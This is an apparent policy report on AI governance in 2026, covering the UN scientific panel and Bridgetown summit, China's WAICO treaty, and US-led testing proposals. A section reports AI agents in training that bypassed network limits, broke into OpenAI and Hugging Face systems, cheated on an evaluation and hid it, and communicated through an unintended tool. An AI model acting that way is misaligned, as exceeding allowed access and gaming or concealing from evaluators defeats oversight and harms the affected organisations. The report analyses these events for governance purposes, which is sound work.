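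Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want the UN to draw up a common baseline for safety from existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. This is more realistic than starting afresh, because many governments and developers have already accepted parts of it. They would add a trust fund, like the one that supports the IPCC, to pay for poorer countries and groups to attend.

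### The brief on misaligned agents

The panel's first brief concerned a security breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Some agents bypassed limits on their network access and broke into parts of both companies' systems. They also cheated on an evaluation and hid the attempt. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that OpenAI had not designed for that purpose, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

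The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and earlier research. It defined loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long expected this to require a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

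The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one is that OpenAI's systems lacked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security might contain today's agents, but the panel doubted that it would be enough for agents that can understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not estimate how likely or how close a severe loss of control might be. It made no recommendations, but it described how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage similar risks.

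*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel blamed the wrong party. It contends that the system worked as its makers had built it, and that harmful shortcuts were the natural result of OpenAI giving the agents a fixed goal, taking away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing its rules weakly. The paper also objects to the panel's language, for example its statement that some agents "willingly" gave up a reward to benefit the group, and argues that the panel neglected the obvious remedy of making companies pay for the damage they cause. The panel did discuss liability, but said it was difficult to establish who caused a given harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one company to cover.

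The critics are right that a court can hold a company responsible without deciding whether its software has goals. But their explanation is compatible with the panel's. If ordinary training produces agents that take harmful shortcuts whenever the rules are weak, OpenAI is responsible for the breach, and every developer that trains agents the same way needs to know about the problem. Liability is also a poor remedy for a disaster that would bankrupt the company. The panel could not have recommended a liability law anyway, because its mandate forbids prescriptions.

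### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

At the close Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants it to contain:

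- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice

Guterres wants states to finish the framework within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The deadline would be November 2027, about six months after the second Dialogue and two months after the start of the General Assembly session that can review both bodies, so governments could do much of the work at meetings they already plan to hold.

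It is less clear what kind of oversight he means. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a company can refuse access to independent evaluators unless a law or contract requires it. The framework would probably become a template for national rules. Oversight would then be strong only in countries that wrote it into law, and it would matter most in the United States and China.

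Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. Small states buy systems they did not help design and had little say in the rules that govern them. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

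An interviewer asked Mottley whether an AI company should owe compensation when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and added that the switch should be a condition of sale. The switch would help if a model that Barbados used began to malfunction, but it would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a server abroad. Compensation would cover that case, if a court could make the company pay. Barbados is a tiny market, so a developer could decline to sell there on those terms. Developers would find the clause much harder to refuse if dozens of small states adopted it, and a UN framework could help those states do so.

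The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and governments did not adopt the framework, choose an overseer or accept any obligation. The programme left out military uses of AI, though Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons while there.

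Some governments would go further. In September, Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission supported it. By the time of the summit, 32 countries did, still fewer than a fifth of UN members. Finland's minister at the summit said the meeting had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

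### Is the panel independent?

Critics have questioned the panel's links to the AI industry since before its first report. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work it assesses.

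The resolution makes conflicts of interest more likely. The panel has no budget of its own, so it needs donors, and many people who fund AI research have also invested in AI. The UN must publish the contributions, but the resolution does not require it to publish members' disclosures, and does not specify what should happen when a member has a conflict. The member governments of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart set rules on such conflicts.

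When the panel's members were announced, a representative of the Trump administration criticised the "nontransparent" selection and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The concern about ceding authority is weak, because the panel has no authority over AI. The criticism of the selection is harder to answer, because three UN bodies reviewed the candidates and Guterres drew up the list.

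The panel should publish every member's interests and keep members from drafting findings about their own employers or funders. Barring everyone with a corporate job would be a mistake, because much of the most advanced research happens inside companies and outsiders find it hard to follow. The resolution leaves the rules of procedure open, so the panel could probably adopt these disclosure and drafting rules without waiting for governments.

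### Limited power and slow reviews

The UN has no power over AI companies. The digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few developers and their host governments can slow the technology down. The United States is the most important of those governments, and in September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Oweke calls winning over Washington "an extremely uphill task".

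Several of the companies' leaders have called for governments to act together, and three of them briefed the Security Council that same week, but Oweke says the companies have not taken part meaningfully in the UN's AI discussions. He expects them to take part more often now. That would give diplomats better information, though companies would still be free to ignore what the diplomats decided.

Oweke also says that the review in 2027 or 2028 is the only scheduled chance to give the two bodies more power. According to the panel's first report, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for the 24 months between the resolution and the earliest possible review, the tasks would become between 11 and 64 times longer:

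2^(24/7) ≈ 11 and 2^(24/4) = 64

However, governments could legally strengthen the panel before that date if enough of them wanted to. Any UN member can propose a new resolution at any time, as the United States and China have both done on AI.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after asking for a framework within a year. The panel and the Dialogue should survive his departure, because a resolution established them and the panel members' terms run until 2029. His newer proposals, the framework and the global fund, are more vulnerable because they depend heavily on someone senior continuing to ask governments for them. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Hickok and colleagues described building on the fund and Guterres's other Geneva initiatives as a key task for his successor. The next Secretary-General will also recommend the next 40 panel members, if the General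 Assembly keeps the panel.

### What the UN could do best

Guterres responds to doubts about the UN by arguing that it has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. The attendance in Geneva supports his argument, since no other forum has brought so many newcomers into the discussion. But broad membership also makes agreement difficult, because some countries gain from faster AI development while others mainly fear it. A text that all of them can accept is likely to be weak.

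Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks countries should make their own rules wherever national rules are enough. She thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

Sharing reports of AI incidents seems the most promising use of the UN's wide membership. The panel noted in its September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses as well as crashes, and Guterres asked for the same for AI in Bridgetown. A government can also report an accident without accepting anyone else's views on how fast AI should advance, so rivals might cooperate on reporting even if they agree on little else.

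Neither of the UN's new bodies could currently run such a system. The panel may only analyse existing research, and the Dialogue meets for two days a year. UN members would have to create a small office or give the work to an existing agency, such as the International Telecommunication Union. They would also need information from companies. The panel learned about the Hugging Face breach largely from the two companies' own disclosures and from METR, and a developer with more to hide might have disclosed much less.

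The UN could start by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and what a report should contain. Governments could then require companies by law to report these incidents. Until the United States did so, the reporting system would miss many of the most important cases, though it could still warn a bank in Barbados about an attack that had already succeeded elsewhere.

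## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body with its own founding treaty, which the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue lack. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the treaty in Shanghai less than a year later. Its stated aims are mainly to help countries acquire AI and agree on technical standards for it. Official accounts of the treaty mention no power to test or inspect dangerous systems. WAICO does not yet appear to be operating.

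### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping took up the plan at a summit of Pacific economies that November, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Yet no country had formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which draws on Reuters.

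Eight more countries signed at the end of July, and 38 had signed by early November. China calls all of them founding members, but each still had to ratify the agreement. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first to ratify, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

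The treaty is therefore probably not in force, unless its drafters set a very low threshold for entry into force. That would not be slow, since the IAEA's statute took nine months to enter into force and WAICO's treaty was less than five months old by early December.

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said it was still working to get the organisation running, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). Guo also spoke of preparations. Neither announcement named a head, any staff or a building.

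### What the agreement provides

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

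*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three objectives: wider international cooperation, more access to AI technologies and services, and the promotion of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make systems from different suppliers work together, and support open-source development, in which developers publish software or models for others to use and adapt.

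These accounts do not cover the organisation's governing bodies, voting rules, budget, admission procedure or conditions for entry into force. The voting rules matter most for the smaller members. If members had equal votes, as at CERN, China could pay most of the budget and still be outvoted. If votes were weighted by contribution, the other members' role would be closer to that of an advisory council.

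Joining seems easy in practice. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that the eight later signatories joined on 30 and 31 July, several through their ambassadors in China. The eight included Iran and Georgia, which have little in common politically. This fits Guey and colleagues' classification of the organisation as open to every state.

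### Who joined and who did not

Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) names all 29 original signatories. With the eight that Fudan University lists, they are:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
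| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

None of these 37 countries belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not sign in July either. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference, but his country is not on the list.

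The absences limit what the organisation could do about the most powerful systems. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has not joined. Belfield's proposed agreement would threaten to cut off a developer's chips, but WAICO could not do this because China is the only main country in the advanced chip supply chain that signed in July.

They also leave the organisation lopsided, because China has more AI computing power than all the other founders combined. Anything WAICO distributes will probably come largely from China.

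### What members hope to get

At the conference Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to Caixin Global. He also promised centres for applying AI, in partnership with blocs such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI system for early weather warnings in 30 countries.

Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. If China spread them evenly across the 134 countries in the developing world's negotiating bloc at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year. Over a few years, that is enough to train the staff of a small regulatory office, which could matter a good deal in a country without one, but it will not create an AI industry.

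Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for better access to advanced models and computing power. Caixin Global lists no pledge of computing power among Xi's promises. Open models are easier to share because anyone can download them, but that also means a country can use them without joining WAICO.

Some members have more specific aims. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia and said that governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that taking part would help promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. He also wants transparent rules for technologies that operate across borders.

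Much of the practical help seems to be available to non-members, because China has promised it to developing countries in general. Membership adds a say in the rules, especially the technical standards. Common standards could make it easier for a small country that buys all its AI from abroad to change suppliers. They could also favour the country whose companies sent the most engineers to help write them, which among the founders is likely to be China.

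### Development or control?

Helping countries use AI is a different task from preventing dangerous AI. A government that wants a weather-warning system needs data, trained staff and a model that works in local languages, while one worried about an AI agent escaping human control needs access to the developer's tests and some way to stop the system if the results are bad.

WAICO's known functions belong almost entirely to the first task. Safety is among its stated purposes, but the accounts of the treaty include no duty to test a model before release, report an accident or admit an inspector. The list may be incomplete, since the Russian news agency Prime describes these functions as only some of the main ones. But a right to inspect data centres in China and Russia would be an extraordinary concession by both governments, and it is hard to believe that every official account would omit it.

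The organisation's support for open-source development could even make control harder, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. WAICO would pursue both wider access and protection against misuse, two aims that the Carnegie Endowment saw as conflicting. This could help, because the same members could decide that some models were too dangerous to release openly. But most are joining to get more access, so they have little reason to press for restrictions.

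Setting technical standards is the most likely way for WAICO to gain a role in AI safety. Caixin Global reports that António Guterres used the Shanghai conference to call for governance standards that countries would mutually recognise, covering model testing, risk identification and liability. WAICO could write a common set of tests for models that its members' governments buy. A Chinese developer that wanted to sell to dozens of governments would then have a commercial reason to pass those tests.

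This power would be modest but useful, because Western institutions have little influence over Chinese developers. It would not affect a company that released its weights for free and sold nothing to governments. It would also require the host government to accept public findings that Chinese models were unsafe.

### A fairer order or a Chinese one?

Xi describes the organisation as China's answer to the call of the "Global South", the world's developing countries. In this account, a small group of countries and companies controls a technology that everyone will depend on, and WAICO would give the rest a share of the benefits and a say in the decisions. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres making a similar point at the conference: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Tokayev said the organisation could become a leading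 institution in shaping global AI.

The complaint about inequality is well founded, and the membership gives China's account some support, since most of the founders are developing countries. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large democracies with independent foreign policies, so the founders are not simply a group of Chinese clients. But WAICO can't yet claim to represent the developing world. Even if all 38 founders belonged to the UN bloc of 134 developing countries, they would make up only 28 per cent of it, and Russia is not a member of that bloc.

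Others see WAICO as an instrument of Chinese influence. Caixin Global describes the launch as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". TNW also says that analysts see WAICO as a body for countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act.

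There is good evidence that China has a central role. It proposed the organisation, will host it and was the first to ratify, and its planning agency reports on the preparations. Russia's decree requires the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the party that keeps the original text and records who has joined. But a depositary's duties are clerical, and a host often does most of the early work, so none of this proves that China will control later decisions. The budget, the voting rules and the nationality of senior staff will be better evidence of whether it will. A public decision against China's wishes would be even stronger evidence that it does not.

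The two readings are compatible, because China can gain influence by giving poorer countries things they want, as richer countries have long done through aid programmes. The practical question for Zambia or Laos is probably whether the help is good and what it commits them to, for example whether they could later replace a Chinese system with one from elsewhere.

### A rival to the UN?

WAICO operates outside the UN system, so the General Assembly cannot change its mandate or appoint its leaders. On 17 July, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry how WAICO would relate to the UN's AI bodies. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China had always favoured governing AI within the UN framework and pointed to its support for the Global Digital Compact, Xinhua reported. He did not describe any formal link between WAICO and the UN bodies.

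Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, so he evidently did not regard it as a threat. It would also compete little with the UN's scientific panel, because none of its known functions involves assessing research. The UN also has a wider reach. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva, more than four times the number of WAICO's founders.

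The overlap with the UN is greater in practical help for poorer countries. More than 20 countries, including China, have joined a UN network for building AI skills and institutions, and Guterres wants a global fund for the same purpose. China could instead give that fund the money it spends through Shanghai. A ministry with two or three AI specialists will also struggle to send them to Geneva, New York and Shanghai. The UN's new bodies have no dedicated budget, so a well-funded organisation in Shanghai could unintentionally draw countries away from them.

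Members might also use WAICO to agree on a common position before UN talks. Doing so could help poorer countries, which often have too few staff to prepare alone, but it could also split UN discussions between a Chinese-led group and an American-led one. At the Geneva meeting, nine days before the signing, Beijing presented its cheap open models as a public good, while Washington warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

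### What Shanghai adds and what it costs

Hosting the headquarters gives China several advantages. Ministers and officials from dozens of countries will have a reason to visit Shanghai regularly, and if they come for the World AI Conference, they will also meet Chinese developers. The organisation's staff will live in China and probably recruit many of their colleagues locally. Chinese ministries and companies can send experts to every meeting at little expense, while a delegation from Dominica has to travel halfway around the world.

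China will also control who enters the country. The headquarters agreement will determine how far it can use that control, but the long dispute over American visas for UN delegates shows that even a clear agreement may not prevent conflict. A similar dispute could arise in Shanghai if a member wanted to bring a critic of the Chinese government or an expert from Taiwan.

The location matters more for some kinds of work than for others. An engineer from Kenya can learn to maintain a weather model in Shanghai as well as anywhere else. Location matters more for setting standards, because other countries may suspect that the host's companies had too much influence. Safety testing would suffer most, because an American developer is unlikely to send an unreleased model, or a description of its security, to an office in a city where the US government fears espionage. Chinese companies would have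 similar doubts about an office in Washington.

Regional offices such as the one Kazakhstan has offered would make the organisation look less Chinese, especially if they controlled their own budgets and decisions. A foreign head would also help. The New Development Bank, founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is also based in Shanghai, and its first president was Indian. A Brazilian or South African head of WAICO might reassure some governments that have stayed out, but would do less to persuade American developers, who would still have to send their secrets to Shanghai.

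## A standards body led by the United States

The main alternative to a global agency is for the United States to test and certify the most capable models itself, and for other countries to adopt its rules. This could start without a treaty, because most of the leading developers are already subject to American law. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published versions of the idea in June and July 2026.

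At a lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June, executives and heads of state discussed Altman's idea of a forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set global standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Hassabis asked for a standards body that the United States would lead in close cooperation with other democracies. Analysts at Brookings called the companies' offer self-serving but thought the G7 should accept it, as long as any agreement was enforceable.

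### The three plans

Each plan builds on an existing American institution. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside his essay. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that now tests models by agreement with their developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, the organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal regulator supervises it.

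| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A federal agency, with licensed private evaluators or its own testers | CAISI | A new body under federal supervision, funded mostly by industry |
| What triggers a test | A training run above 10^25 operations, by a company with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Being one of the most capable models, with thresholds to come later | High scores on benchmarks that the body chooses and updates |
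| What it can forbid | Further releases and, in extreme cases, use of models already released | Nothing; it recommends changes | Nothing at first; later, release in the United States of models that fail |
| How other countries come in | A coalition of democracies that shares chips and gradually admits others | A network of national safety institutes, plus a forum whose members get access to models | International standards that grow out of the American ones |

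The plans differ most over whether the tester can stop a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before the public could use them. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty. That could happen often in the early years, since most of what such a system needs has yet to be built, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A published warning would still put some pressure on the developer, because ignoring it would weaken the company's defense if someone later sued.

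Amodei's essay is much firmer, calling for the government to be able to block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic's framework is more tentative, presenting blocking powers as a set of options and suggesting that governments could begin with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, the evaluator had been unqualified or had too little access, or the evaluation, rather than the agency itself, had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under another, the agency would have to go to court.

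Apart from fines, the framework's main remedy is to bar a developer from releasing further models until it fixes the problem. The model that caused the problem might already be in use by then. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a type of aircraft before it carries passengers.

The revenue and spending tests would exclude more companies than the computing test. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a developer could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days with about 3,200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 million. A start-up that spent $900 million a year on research and earned little would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a test of capability may eventually work better.

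Hassabis would use capability to decide which models are covered, which avoids a threshold that goes out of date. But someone has to measure a model before anyone knows whether it is covered. The developer will usually do this, and it may prefer a low score. Hassabis would have the body develop its own secret tests so that developers could not tailor their models to the questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about state laws. California requires developers to disclose their safety procedures, New York has a similar law, and Illinois adds independent verification. OpenAI would copy these requirements into a federal law that would override state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that override only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own framework. Anthropic's position seems safer, because it would keep a weak federal law from blocking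 stricter state rules.

Altman's international plans are more ambitious than OpenAI's plans for the United States. In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, he proposed a forum that would offer AI to countries and companies that followed its rules. According to SiliconANGLE, it could also govern the developers and protect them from commercial pressure to race. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes certification of countries as well as companies. Yet OpenAI's June plan would not let the American evaluator block any release, so the forum would need powers that OpenAI had not asked Congress to create.

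### What Washington already does

The US government was restricting access to models before any of these plans became law. On 12 June, within two days of Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw both models for a time and restored Fable 5 around the start of July. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026).

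Because the order concerns foreign users, it appears to rest on export-control law, though SiliconANGLE does not name the statute. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict what foreigners receive, even inside the United States, but gives it no general power to decide whether a model is safe for Americans. Still, a developer that cannot quickly separate its foreign users from the rest may have to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did.

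The government seems to have relied on consent in OpenAI's case, though OpenAI may have found it hard to refuse so soon after the order against Anthropic. An informal arrangement like this is quick, but courts have little to review and other developers can't tell what they will have to do.

Officials were also testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks while still writing the rules for those tests. They hoped to have standards and timetables by early August, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, who works for OpenAI, wanted Congress to turn this into a national system, which would then be the base for a global one.

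For a few weeks in July, Hassabis's plan seemed likely to produce a standards body. He had discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival developers, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed the plan. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations.

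### From testing models to slowing them down

The breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face happened during training and testing, so a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to slow down. AI was now helping to build its successors, he wrote, and within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

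1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators can publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators with desks and company laptops can watch a training run as it happens, which none of the pre-release tests would allow.

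The second step may conflict with antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit their output. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support. Altman says OpenAI can begin without an exemption or new legislation. Both may be right, since sharing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to release products. The slowdown that Hassabis's body could coordinate would probably need legal protection from Congress.

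Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump signed a milder accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that Congress could later turn the steps into law.

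Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) accurately describes the result as self-regulation. All three companies had asked for more than this, and even OpenAI's plan would have made government testing compulsory.

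On 30 November, Amodei (2026) listed five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace development. The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* on 2 December that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is starting with 14. The company is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

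The difference between 14 days and 60 shows how far a company will go while its rivals are free to continue, and it gives reason to doubt that voluntary promises like those in the White House accord will slow anyone much.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI during the General Assembly's busiest week, six days before the White House accord. The speakers included Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports the main exchanges.

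Amodei said that badly managed AI could put humanity at risk. He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control. Altman warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI". Both wanted to prevent any one company or country from holding too much of the technology's power, and both described AI's benefits.

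The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right when they told governments that companies could not prevent a disaster alone. He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate nuclear technology to get its benefits and avoid the worst outcomes.

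Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, refused, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He instead offered allies and partners a share of the benefits.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology that would force countries to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He said that every country should be free to choose its own AI and that governments should promote open-source models.

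Kratsios and Fu together ruled out most of what the executives had requested, and each of their governments has a veto in the Council. But Kratsios did not reject American standards that other countries adopt voluntarily. He offered shared benefits similar to the reward in Altman's forum, without the rules its members would have to follow.

### Trump, Xi and the G20

Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit when the Council met. The visit produced a modest result on AI. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, according to a footnote in Amodei's November essay.

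A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped agent attacked Chinese banks from American servers and Beijing suspected the US government. It does not limit what either country may build, and it requires less of them than any of the possible agreements with China that Amodei had ranked by difficulty in his September essay. He ranked a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as biological weapons, as the easiest. Testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

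It may still lead to a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to cap their missiles in 1972. By Amodei's own forecasts, nine years would be far too long to wait.

Britain could also use its G20 presidency, because the G20, unlike the G7, includes China as well as the United States. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either country could block a plan. Britain could propose a board to compare national tests of frontier models, with the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created without a treaty, as an encouraging precedent. Washington would find such a board easier to accept than a global regulator, but Kratsios's words suggest it would probably reject the board too.

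### Jurisdiction and speed

The best argument for an American body is that it could compel the companies that matter most. American courts can enforce an order against Anthropic, Google or OpenAI within days. The Commerce Department showed in June how quickly this can work. A UN body would first have to persuade the US government to act.

American rules can also spread without a treaty. Under Hassabis's plan, a frontier model from any country would eventually have to pass the body's tests before its developer could offer it in the United States. A European or Korean developer with American customers would have a commercial reason to comply, and its own government might accept the results to avoid repeating the tests.

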